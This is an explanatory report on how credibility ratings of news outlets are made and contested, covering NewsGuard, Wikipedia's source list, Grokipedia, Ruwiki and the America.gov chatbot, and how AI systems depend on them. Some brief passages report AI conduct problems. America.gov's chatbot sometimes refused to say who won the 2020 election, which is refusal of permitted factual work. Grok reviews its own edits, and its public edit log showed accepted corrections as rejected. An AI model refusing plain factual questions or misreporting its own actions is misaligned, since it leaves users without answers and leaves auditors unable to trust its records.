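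As a precaution, researchers can repeat an analysis with a second rater and that rater's own cutoff, which is a source-swap test applied to outlets. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* did this by classifying sites first with NewsGuard's cutoff of 60 and then with MBFC's "low" and "very low" categories.

### How NewsGuard's database has changed

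A cutoff can also make a reference set unstable over time if sources' scores change. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) examined NewsGuard's ratings in nine countries and found that scores and coverage had been fairly stable since 2022, especially in the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada.

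According to a published summary of *Best practices for source-based research*, NewsGuard's database grew from 2,375 sources to 12,288 between March 2019 and September 2024, and the average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6. Existing scores rarely changed, so the fall came mainly from new sources with low scores. NewsGuard reviewed each source about every 249 days, but a source's score changed only about every 570 days.

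A change in one outlet's rating can substantially affect a study's results if the outlet is popular. The researchers repeated an earlier study of links that politicians had shared on Twitter, using the same links but the 2024 version of the ratings. The share of untrustworthy links from politicians in the AfD, a German far-right party, roughly doubled. Almost all of the increase occurred because the website of *Bild*, a widely read tabloid, had crossed the cutoff of 60.

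Lühring and colleagues therefore warn against sorting outlets into trustworthy and untrustworthy, and recommend using the full 0–100 score instead. Their results were stable across versions when they used full scores. A chatbot could follow this advice by giving more weight to outlets with higher scores, but one that answers only from approved publishers still needs a cutoff.

#### Coverage

The team checked news sites in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany by hand. According to the Complexity Science Hub (2025), the Vienna research centre where several of the team work, NewsGuard had missed almost no sites with substantial traffic. The few gaps did not favour either political side.

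Coverage is much thinner outside the United States. About 76% of the rated sources were American, according to the team's poster, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025). *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter, found that the most shared unrated sites included several genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India. A chatbot that answered only from rated outlets might have little information about Kenyan politics, even if every rating were correct.

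#### Political bias

Right-leaning sources averaged 26.4 points and left-leaning ones 60.6. These averages cover only the third of sources that NewsGuard had given a political label, most of them American.

The gap could come from biased raters or from real differences between the outlets. Jula Lühring and colleagues think the second is more likely. Lühring, the lead researcher, told the Complexity Science Hub that the United States has many right-wing sites that do not follow professional editorial practices. Small partisan sites often lack a corrections process or do not name their owners, so they lose points whatever their politics.

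The evidence on coverage is good because the researchers looked for missing sites themselves, but the evidence on the scores is weaker. It is mainly that low-scoring sites lack editorial practices and that other raters reached similar results. Nobody outside the company can fully repeat its ratings, which the team's poster lists as a drawback. In a stronger test, new raters from both parties would judge the same articles without knowing which outlet had published them.

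### Whether agreement shows accuracy

Lin and colleagues suggest that if raters with different criteria rank outlets similarly, the differences they find between outlets may be real. The results for Ad Fontes support this because its panels include people from the left, the right and the centre. If political bias explained the other raters' scores, a balanced panel should rank the outlets noticeably differently.

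Several of the sets of ratings are not independent. The Iffy index comes directly from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), so the two would agree even if MBFC were wrong about every site. Lasser and colleagues assembled their ratings from lists that fact-checkers and media organisations had already published. Fact-checkers also read each other's work, so their verdicts on individual claims may not be independent either.

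Combining more raters does not necessarily solve this. The non-profit Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* draw on 28 lists, one of which is the combined score from Lin and colleagues. That score already includes MBFC's ratings, which are also on another of the lists, so they count at least twice. Other lists include Wikipedia editors' discussions of sources. Science Feedback had to convert all the lists to one scale, partly by hand. For example, an analyst gave *Bild* 0.5 because a French magazine had described its circulation as more impressive than its quality.

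Raters can also agree because they reward the same practices, such as naming an owner and labelling advertisements. These practices are signs of a professional newsroom, but they do not make any particular article true. To test accuracy directly, researchers could take random articles from outlets with high, middling and low scores, hide the outlets' names, and check the claims against original records. The six-way comparison did not include such a test.

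Even an accurate rating describes an outlet as a whole. Lin and colleagues point out that low-rated sites often republish articles from agencies such as the Associated Press. A reference set drawn only from high-rated outlets would exclude those copies, which hardly matters if it includes the originals. It would also include any errors those outlets publish.

### Language models as raters

Developers could use language models to rate outlets, which would be much cheaper than hiring analysts. Models that search the web already have to select which pages to rely on.

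Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested how well language models rate the credibility of news sources. For a 2025 version of the study, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 sites. The models had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they did not know it. All nine rated 3,077 of the sites.

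The models agreed with one another much more than with human experts. The rank correlation between two models' ratings averaged 0.79, and the lowest for any pair was 0.60. The correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' averaged 0.50, and the highest for any model was 0.55. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models had learned from similar descriptions of the outlets in their training data. If so, comparing one model's ratings with another's is a poor way to check them.

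Some errors came from mistaking one site for another. Five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, aldf.com, with the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, aldf.org. Among models from the same company, larger ones were more likely to decline to rate unfamiliar sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes.

The "human expert" ratings in this test were the combined scores from Lin and colleagues, many of which are partly predictions. A low correlation could therefore come from errors in the reference as well as in the models.

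The expert scores also affect the finding on political bias. Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert score from each model's score, then compared sites that Democrats tended to share on Twitter with those that Republicans tended to share. All nine models except GPT-4 and o1-mini rated the Democrats' sites more favourably than the expert scores implied, by a statistically significant margin. The true lean is larger than the study found if the expert scores are too harsh on right-leaning outlets, and smaller if they are too lenient.

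When the researchers told the nine models to answer as a Republican, all of them favoured right-leaning outlets. When told to answer as an Independent, five showed no significant lean, and all nine gave ratings closer to the expert scores than they did without a political role. Whoever writes a model's instructions can therefore shift its ratings, even without changing the list of sources.

#### Later studies

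*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) also compared models' ratings of 2,302 outlets with those of NewsGuard and MBFC, to examine how models arrive at a rating. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (2026), Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt asked three models to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets, then compared the results with MBFC's ratings and with surveys of the public. The figures for American outlets are rank correlations.

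| Compared with | Models' credibility ratings |
|---|---|
| MBFC | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Democrats | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Independents | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Republicans | −0.24 to −0.01 |

MBFC's ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with Democrats' trust in the outlets and −0.47 with Republicans', though the second figure was not statistically significant. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may appear to lean left because they follow the experts, whose ratings are closer to Democrats' opinions. This explanation does not settle whether the experts are right, but it means that a designating body that picks MBFC as its reference will probably find the models accurate, while one that picks a survey of Republicans will find almost no relationship between the survey and the models' ratings.

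The correlations with MBFC are much higher than the 0.50 in the earlier study. One likely reason is that the 47 outlets were well known, while the earlier list included thousands of obscure sites. MBFC's ratings may also have been in the models' training data. About 2% of the explanations from one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, mentioned rating organisations such as MBFC. If a model repeats a published rating instead of assessing the outlet, its agreement adds no new evidence.

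*Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, is more careful. It treats a match with MBFC as agreement with one professional standard, and explicitly not as the truth about an outlet.

### Publishers' complaints about NewsGuard

Conservative outlets have accused NewsGuard of political bias for years. The Washington Free Beacon compared its scores for American conservative sites with those for Chinese state media:

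| Outlet | NewsGuard score |
|---|---|
| Daily Wire | 49.5 |
| China Daily | 44.5 |
| China Global Television Network | 44.5 |
| One America News Network | 22.5 |
| Newsmax | 20 |
| The Federalist | 17.5 |

All six score below 60, so NewsGuard calls all of them unreliable. The complaint is about their order. China Daily passed the criterion on false content, worth 22 points, although NewsGuard says the paper has published misleading claims about China's treatment of the Uyghurs. Newsmax failed the same criterion over claims about health, US politics and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

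Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, accused the *Free Beacon* of picking examples to fit its argument. He pointed out that Fox News and the *New York Post* score well above China Daily, and said many other conservative sites are rated credible. He said Newsmax, unlike China Daily, had published enough false claims to fail.

NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. Skibinski also conceded that NewsGuard may therefore miss falsehoods in Chinese state media, because the Chinese government suppresses evidence, but he considered this standard better than guessing. Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative group America First Legal, argued that NewsGuard should not rate Chinese state outlets at all. That would reduce coverage, but it would avoid comparing outlets whose claims are not equally easy to check.

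The *Free Beacon* also complained about its own label. NewsGuard had cited one of its articles, about a link between medical records software and voter registration, as an example of false information. The *Free Beacon* produced web pages that supported the article, and NewsGuard removed the example without accepting that it had made an error. The site's score stayed at 80 because it had lost the 20 points for disclosing its ownership only on its terms of service page and for not telling readers that it has a conservative perspective.

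The *Free Beacon* also counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who gave to Republicans. These donations are a reason to check the ratings for bias, but they do not show that any particular score is wrong.

Some complaints come from the left. The website Consortium News sued NewsGuard for defamation, and a federal court in New York dismissed the case, as NewsGuard (2026) told the Federal Trade Commission.

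How much these scores affect AI models is uncertain. NewsGuard says on its website that leading AI companies use its data. Skibinski told the Washington Free Beacon that these companies license only a product about Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not the ratings of American sites. Anthropic and Microsoft said they do not train models on NewsGuard's data. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond.

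### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

The US government became involved in the dispute through advertising. Advertising agencies use credibility ratings to keep their clients' advertisements off unreliable sites, so a low score can cost a publisher money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleged that agencies had coordinated their decisions about which sites to avoid.

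In September 2025 the FTC set a condition on the advertising group Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of a competitor, Interpublic. Omnicom may not refuse to advertise with a publisher because of its political or ideological viewpoint, unless a client specifically asks it to (FTC, 2025). NewsGuard regards the order as a blacklist aimed at its business. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), an opinion piece that sides with NewsGuard, traces the FTC's action to Newsmax's anger about its score.

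The FTC had also demanded records from NewsGuard in its investigation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Extends Ad Boycott Probe a Judge Said Violates Free Speech* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in 2025 that the investigation was retaliation against an advocacy group. NewsGuard asked the FTC to withdraw the demand in January 2026 and sued the agency on 6 February.

In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) argued that the FTC was punishing it for its opinions. It cited a Supreme Court ruling that the government may not decide the right balance of private expression. According to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026), the FTC replied that NewsGuard could not show that the investigation was retaliatory. It also said NewsGuard had misrepresented remarks by the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. *FTC Won't Quash NewsGuard Subpoena* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the agency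 refused in March to withdraw its demand.

The FTC dropped its demand for records on 17 April, after three more advertising groups, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, had agreed to similar conditions. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they promised not to collude in using NewsGuard or other raters to decide where to buy advertising. The FTC told the court that these settlements had resolved its concerns about NewsGuard.

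NewsGuard said the settlements worsened its position by discouraging large agencies from buying its ratings. Judge Dabney Friedrich still refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have temporarily restrained the FTC during the case. A lawyer for NewsGuard told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge had found no proof of irreparable harm.

In June NewsGuard asked a federal appeals court to reverse that decision, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). At a hearing in early October 2026, the latest step reported, the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal concerns free speech and the government's powers, so the court can decide it without ruling on whether NewsGuard's scores are accurate.

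## Wikipedia's source rules and the rival encyclopedias

Wikipedia's volunteer editors also rate news outlets, but they argue about each rating in public and nobody pays for the result. Their decisions matter for AI because benchmarks such as FActScore use Wikipedia as a reference set, and developers train models on it.

Sources are chosen differently at two newer encyclopedias. A language model chooses them for Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched in October 2025. Editors who work within Russian law choose them for Ruwiki, a Russian copy of Wikipedia.

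### The verifiability rule

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a citation for every quotation and for any statement that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The citation must be to a reliable source that directly supports the material. The editor who adds the material has to provide the citation, and other editors may delete material that lacks one. They should immediately remove poorly sourced contentious claims about living people.

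A critic therefore only has to show that no reliable source supports a sentence, not that the sentence is false. The policy used to describe this standard as "verifiability, not truth", according to Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth*. In the terms used for AI models, it is a test of fidelity. A resident who watched the town's bridge open in 1932 would need a published source for that date to correct an article that gives the year as 1931.

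The essay, which is opinion and not policy, argues that articles must also match known facts. On that view, editors who know that a good newspaper has made a mistake should not repeat it.

Editors must also cover all majority and significant minority views that appear in reliable sources. A source's rating can therefore affect which opinions an article includes, as well as which facts. If every outlet that holds a certain view has a low rating, the article may omit that view.

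### The list of repeatedly discussed sources

Wikipedia editors kept having the same arguments about the same outlets, so in 2018 they began the perennial sources list, which summarises past discussions. An outlet qualifies after two significant discussions or one formal request for comment. According to the list, most editors consider a noticeboard discussion significant if at least two people comment on the reliability of a source named in the heading. For any other discussion, they expect at least three people to comment.

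| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors normally accept it in its areas of expertise | CNN, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Nation* |
| Marginally reliable | Editors disagree, or it depends on the claim | *China Daily*, *National Review*, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about living people | The Daily Wire, The Federalist, Daily Kos |
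| Deprecated | Editors may cite it only in a few situations | *Daily Mail*, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to it, usually because of spam | Natural News, ZoomInfo, OpIndia |

The list omits good sources that nobody has argued about, such as a careful local newspaper. Even a top-rated source is still subject to the ordinary rules.

Some ratings depend on the subject or the date. Editors consider the *New York Post* marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They accept CNET articles published before October 2020, when the technology site changed owners. They disagree about articles from the next two years, and consider the site unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. A benchmark builder who copied only the latest label would exclude older articles that editors accept.

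Wikipedia's editors sometimes disagree with NewsGuard. NewsGuard gives *China Daily* and China Global Television Network the same score, but Wikipedia's editors deprecated the network and rated the newspaper marginal. They also rate the Daily Wire below *China Daily*, while NewsGuard scores it five points higher.

These ratings apply only to the English Wikipedia. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media. In 2022 an EU team that tracks disinformation reported that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions were citing pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted. A developer who scored a model in each language against that language's Wikipedia would be relying on sources chosen by several groups with different standards.

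### How editors make and reverse a decision

A decision normally goes through these steps:

1. An editor raises the source on the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, a public forum.
2. If the discussion does not settle the matter, someone opens a request for comment, which invites other editors to choose a rating and explain why. It usually runs for about a month.
3. An editor who took no part reads the arguments and writes a closing summary, which should reflect their quality as well as the number of people on each side.
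4. Editors update the list and link it to the archived discussion.
5. Anyone who thinks the summary misread the discussion can ask for a review, and anyone with new evidence can start another discussion.

In 2017, the *Daily Mail* became the first source Wikipedia deprecated. Editors cited its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. Opponents of the decision said the paper was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. *The Times* suspected that editors simply disliked the paper's opinions. Editors confirmed the decision in 2018, though they can still cite the *Mail* for what it says about itself. NewsGuard, by contrast, withdrew a similar finding.

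Editors have also softened decisions. In 2019 they deprecated a group of outlets associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the television channel 112 Ukraine. In 2020 someone pointed out that nobody had specifically discussed that channel. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors then discussed it and gave it the milder rating of "generally unreliable." The mistake was easy to find because the 2019 discussion was still available.

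Wikipedia's editors have downgraded Fox News since 2010, when they decided it was biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they withdrew that rating for politics and science, and by June 2024 they considered it generally unreliable on both. In 2020 they objected that it had played down the COVID-19 pandemic, faced allegations of spreading misinformation about climate change, and reported nonexistent "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities.

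### The ruling on the Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. It publishes widely quoted counts of antisemitic incidents and a database of hate symbols. In April 2024, Wikipedia editors began to discuss its reliability on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, antisemitism and hate symbols. The discussion lasted two months and involved 120 editors. Some defended the ADL on every subject, while others called it "categorically unreliable".

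The ADL's critics objected that it had changed its method to classify pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. They also objected to its use of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which they consider broad enough to suppress legitimate criticism of Israel. However, the definition has official support, including from the US State Department and dozens of governments. Some critics also cited statements by the ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, that its own staff had criticised.

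In June 2024 the discussion ended with a different decision on each subject:

- On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, the ADL is generally unreliable. This includes claims that pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic.
- On antisemitism that does not involve Israel or Zionism, it is roughly reliable.
- Its database is reliable on whether a hate symbol exists and on simple facts about it, but not on details such as the symbol's history.

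An administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a "pro-Israeli advocacy group" and had published misinformation without retracting it.

The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise the organisation. More than 40 Jewish organisations, including the Jewish Federations of North America and B'nai B'rith International, also criticised the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in such decisions.

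Advocacy alone cannot justify the lower rating, because editors consider other advocacy groups, such as Amnesty International, generally reliable. The claim about uncorrected misinformation is a better reason, and anyone can check it against the examples in the archive.

More evidence about the incidents would not settle the dispute over the definition of antisemitism. Suppose a monitoring group records 300 incidents in a month, and 100 of them are protests where speakers opposed Zionism without mentioning Jews. A model would report 300 antisemitic incidents under a broad definition and 200 under a narrow one. Whoever writes the answer key could state the definition in the question or leave the question out.

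### Criticism of the list

Many American conservatives think the list favours the left. Its top category includes CNN, MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) and the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that many conservatives distrust. Editors have deprecated and blacklisted the conservative Heritage Foundation.

They also put left-wing sites such as Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats in low categories, and *The Wall Street Journal* and Britain's conservative *Daily Telegraph* in the highest. These examples are evidence against a blanket rejection of conservative outlets. Conservative outlets may still be treated more strictly in doubtful cases, but testing that would require comparing how outlets on both sides were treated for similar errors.

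Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left in 2002, is one of its best-known critics. In *Nine Theses on Wikipedia*, published in autumn 2025, he called for an end to source blacklists and to decisions by consensus. He also proposed letting editors publish competing articles on the same subject, letting readers rate articles, and identifying Wikipedia's most powerful editors by name.

Competing articles would let readers see disagreements. They would also make Wikipedia harder to use as a reference set, because a benchmark builder would have to choose an article before scoring an answer.

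Defenders reply that editors judge accuracy separately from political bias and that anyone can read their reasons. Wikipedia's other founder, Jimmy Wales, also defended the rules on CNN in November 2025, saying that a peer-reviewed medical paper should count for more than a claim in a tabloid (Wilmot, 2026, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*). Few people would dispute that example, but it is harder to choose between two newspapers, or between a newspaper and an advocacy group.

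Wales has also criticised Wikipedia's neutrality. The article "Gaza genocide" presented a genocide by Israel as fact. Wales wanted it to say instead that governments, legal bodies and other organisations had either used or rejected that description. Editors who had spent a long time weighing the evidence objected, and one replied that Wales "is just an editor". A founder therefore has no special power over an article. The dispute shows that editors can agree on which sources to use and still disagree about how to summarise them.

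#### Pressure from Congress

In August 2025 two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, James Comer and Nancy Mace, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation. They asked for records about organised attempts to manipulate articles, and for information identifying editors whom Wikipedia's arbitration committee had disciplined. Their evidence included an ADL report on anti-Israel editing. The foundation said it welcomed the chance to answer their questions.

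In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, complained to the Wikimedia Foundation about Wikipedia's source list, contrasting its ratings of liberal and conservative organisations.

Most editors use pseudonyms, so outsiders cannot easily check them for conflicts of interest. Editors fear that publishing their names would lead to harassment, especially on subjects such as Gaza. Publishing names could help expose editors who secretly work together, though it would not show whether a rating was correct.

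Wilmot reports that by December 2026 the Trump administration had also attacked Wikipedia. She attributes part of the growing pressure to AI, because chatbots repeat so much of Wikipedia's content.

### Grokipedia

Musk considered Wikipedia too liberal and nicknamed it "Wokepedia". Michigan Public's *What Wikipedia and Grokipedia are saying about each other* (2025) describes Grokipedia as a rival that incorporates Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company. Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026.

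Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying. Musk said that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

#### Who controls the edits

Readers can highlight a passage and submit a suggestion, but they cannot edit the article themselves. Grok approves or rejects each suggestion, and each article has a public log of the results. In the first few months, Grok decided on half of all suggestions within about three minutes.

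CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported in February that Grok was proposing most of the changes to Grokipedia as well as approving them. A model that reviews its own suggestions may miss an error for the same reason it made the error.

#### Which sources it cites

Researchers could compare the two encyclopedias closely because so many of their articles overlap. The largest comparison, *What did Elon change?* (2025), used 883,858 articles, or 99.8% of Grokipedia, downloaded within three days of the launch. It examined how closely the text and citations matched Wikipedia's. It also cites a smaller review by Taha Yasseri of the 1,800 most-edited Wikipedia articles that have Grokipedia versions. Yasseri found that Grokipedia borrowed heavily from Wikipedia but put fluent narrative ahead of attribution.

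Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that more than half of Grokipedia's entries largely follow Wikipedia, sometimes word for word. Grok heavily rewrote a smaller group, often on sensitive subjects, and added many less reputable sources.

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the online safety researcher Renée DiResta cites Indicator's figures showing that about 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, are to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider deprecated or generally unreliable. She writes that the two encyclopedias differ most on controversial subjects.

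| Articles on controversial subjects that cite | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "generally unreliable" source | 85.3% | 53% |
| At least one blacklisted source | Nearly 22% | 2.0% |

The first row partly reflects article length. If 6% of citations were unreliable and spread at random, an article with 10 citations would have a 46% chance of including at least one, and an article with 50 would have a 95% chance. A longer article can therefore look worse even if its sources are just as good on average. The row also shows that Wikipedia's editors often don't follow their list.

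A larger problem is that the comparison uses Wikipedia's ratings to judge an encyclopedia whose founder rejects them. Repeating the comparison with another rater's scores would be a source-swap test. The scientific record is clear enough, though, to judge some claims without rating outlets. DiResta found that Grokipedia treats it as uncertain whether vaccines cause autism, and cites discredited researchers and a retracted paper. Large studies in several countries have found that vaccines do not cause autism.

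#### Five months without edits

In 2026 DiResta and a colleague, Ronald Robertson, noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they suggested adding that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, which nobody disputed. That suggestion got no decision either.

DiResta and Robertson (2026) then collected 225,496 suggestions from 34,519 pages. They report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia had neither accepted nor rejected any in the previous three months. In total, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok approved 12 suggestions on 24 April and none after that.

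DiResta and Robertson found no sign that Grok kept changing articles in the background after the visible queue stopped. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and the main text had not changed on any of them. A flood of spam is also unlikely to have caused the stop, because users had labelled 97% of their suggestions as factual updates and Grok had been accepting about three-quarters of such updates.

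They found a separate fault in the log. Grok appears to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Each suggestion was attached to a highlighted passage, and when the passage disappeared, some accepted suggestions changed to "rejected" in the log. For example, Grok had approved ten edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. An auditor who relied on the log would underestimate how often Grok had accepted corrections.

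Old errors on Grokipedia can also spread to chatbots. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many.

#### After the restart

Grokipedia began accepting edits again in late September 2026. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a new version, 0.3, with a different logo and redesigned pages.

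The restart did not immediately bring articles up to date. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator checked Grokipedia's pages on ten countries whose leadership had changed since April, and eight named the wrong head of government, according to Silverman (2026), in *Briefing*. Grokipedia still listed Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Wikipedia's editors had made that change the same day. Mantzarlis chose the countries because their facts had changed, so his check measures how current Grokipedia is, not its overall error rate.

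In November the journalism professor Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact, reviewed Grokipedia's coverage of himself. One article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. The other was about the right person but contained 32 errors in 5,600 words. Adair (2026) writes in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Grok seemed to have invented only seven of the erroneous details. Wikipedia's 700-word article had no errors.

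Adair could measure accuracy directly because he knew the facts. But the articles are about one person, so his experience cannot show how often Grokipedia is wrong in general.

Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding details in obscure parts of the web and adding context that Wikipedia lacks, and he thinks it can bring balance to articles that need it. Wikipedia's article about him gives space to trivial events, neglects more important ones and includes no criticism of his work. He suggests that Wikipedia's overworked editors could learn from Grokipedia how to use AI for research.

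### Ruwiki

Ruwiki began in 2023 as a copy of the Russian-language Wikipedia. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, had headed Wikimedia RU, an organisation that supported Wikipedia in Russia, for years. Medeyko said from the start that Ruwiki would obey Russian law. Since 2022 that law has made it a crime to spread what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces, so Ruwiki's editors cannot freely describe the war in Ukraine.

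*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025), by Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, compares more than 1.9 million articles in Russian Wikipedia and its fork, Ruwiki. Ruwiki's editors had left most of the articles unchanged, but those they revised included politically sensitive ones, such as articles about Ukraine.

This pattern could mislead someone who compares the two encyclopedias using a random sample. If editors had altered 2% of articles, a sample of 100 would contain only about two altered ones, and Ruwiki would look almost identical to Wikipedia. A comparison has to sample disputed subjects separately.

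Ruwiki's promoters now recommend it as a foundation for AI answers. IBTimes UK's *The Blue Footnote Illusion* (2026), a promotional article that the site labels "Contributor Content", presents Ruwiki as a closed collection that editors have checked. The article is right that ordinary chatbots often add links that are broken or do not support the answer. A closed collection can make citations easier to follow, but the reader can confirm only that the answer matches Ruwiki.

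For example, a user might ask which country Crimea belongs to. An encyclopedia that follows Russian law has to treat Crimea as part of Russia, which annexed it in 2014, but the UN General Assembly has affirmed that it belongs to Ukraine. A chatbot that relied only on Ruwiki could cite its source accurately and still give an answer that most governments reject.

### Who decides, and who can appeal

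| | Who decides | Are the reasons public? | Can an outsider appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | Yes, in archived discussions | Yes, by starting a new discussion, but other editors decide |
| Grokipedia | Grok, which Musk's company controls | Partly, through a log that contains errors | Readers can submit a suggestion, but Grok decides |
| Ruwiki | Its own editors, within Russian law | The legal limits are public | No appeal can restore what the law forbids |

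Wikipedia gives critics the best chance of a meaningful appeal because they can read the original arguments and answer them. DiResta and Robertson quote a similar judgment from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that Wikipedia's openness makes bias "visible and contestable".

An appeal still takes time and some knowledge of the rules. The ADL has a large staff and the support of dozens of organisations, but it could not overturn the decision without persuading the editors. Someone with fewer resources may find Grokipedia's form easier to use when Grok is processing suggestions. For five months Grok did not process them. Users kept submitting corrections, and one frequent contributor complained publicly that the queue had stopped. Someone he identified as an xAI employee acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end.

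## America.gov, a chatbot limited to official sources

A government can avoid arguing about outside sources by using only its own publications. The United States tried this on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that uses federal websites to answer questions. When people asked it over the next two days who won the 2020 presidential election, it first answered correctly, then sometimes refused to answer, and later answered correctly again.

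### What the site promises

Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that America.gov's main promise is that all its answers come from official government websites and link to the pages they use. According to the site, third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers, and it does not offer campaign or party information.

Visitors can type or speak a question, or upload a PDF, without an account. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, puts the number of official sources at more than 29,000. The answers come from Google's Gemini and Grok from SpaceXAI, which also runs Grokipedia. The site does not prominently name either model, but Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, confirmed to reporters that it uses both.

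The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, operates the site. The National Design Studio, a White House team, built it. The government therefore chooses the reference sources, writes them, and decides which questions the chatbot may answer.

For now, the chatbot only answers questions and links to official pages. An executive order Trump signed at the launch gives the White House budget office 90 days to tell agencies how to connect their services (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, but not tax filing, the intelligence agencies or the Department of War. From 2027, people should be able to apply for benefits such as Medicare through the site, so a wrong answer could do them more harm.

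At least one reply did not come from an official source. Users who typed "play Minecraft" got a rewrite of the poem that ends the game, with the player called a "constituent". This hidden joke is harmless, but it shows that someone can add a reply to the chatbot without first publishing it on a government website.

### Answers that contradicted the president

Reporters first asked the chatbot about Trump's own claims. The Associated Press tried several during the launch, and ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports the results. Legum (2026) tried others in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, written for a newsletter that is openly critical of Trump.

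| Trump's position | The chatbot's answer on 29 September |
|---|---|
| Widespread fraud decided the 2020 election | Official federal sources do not show this |
| A third term might be possible | The 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and Trump has been elected twice |
| Climate change is a hoax | Recent warming comes largely from human greenhouse gas emissions |
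| Grocery prices have "come way down" since Joe Biden was president | Official prices have not fallen sharply since January 2025 |
| Tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden | There were 139 Chapter 12 farm bankruptcies in 2023 |
| Americans pay the world's lowest prices for prescription drugs | Official US data do not show this |
| Trump was the first president to give up his salary | George Washington, Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy had also declined theirs |

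The public record supports the chatbot's answer about the election. Biden won, repeated audits and recounts found no significant fraud, and the Trump administration reached the same conclusion at the time. Climate scientists also agree that human emissions cause most of the recent warming.

The answer on farms is less complete because it covers only one year and one type of bankruptcy, designed for family farmers and fishermen. Still, four years at that rate would produce about 560 cases, so the missing figures are unlikely to support a claim of tens of thousands.

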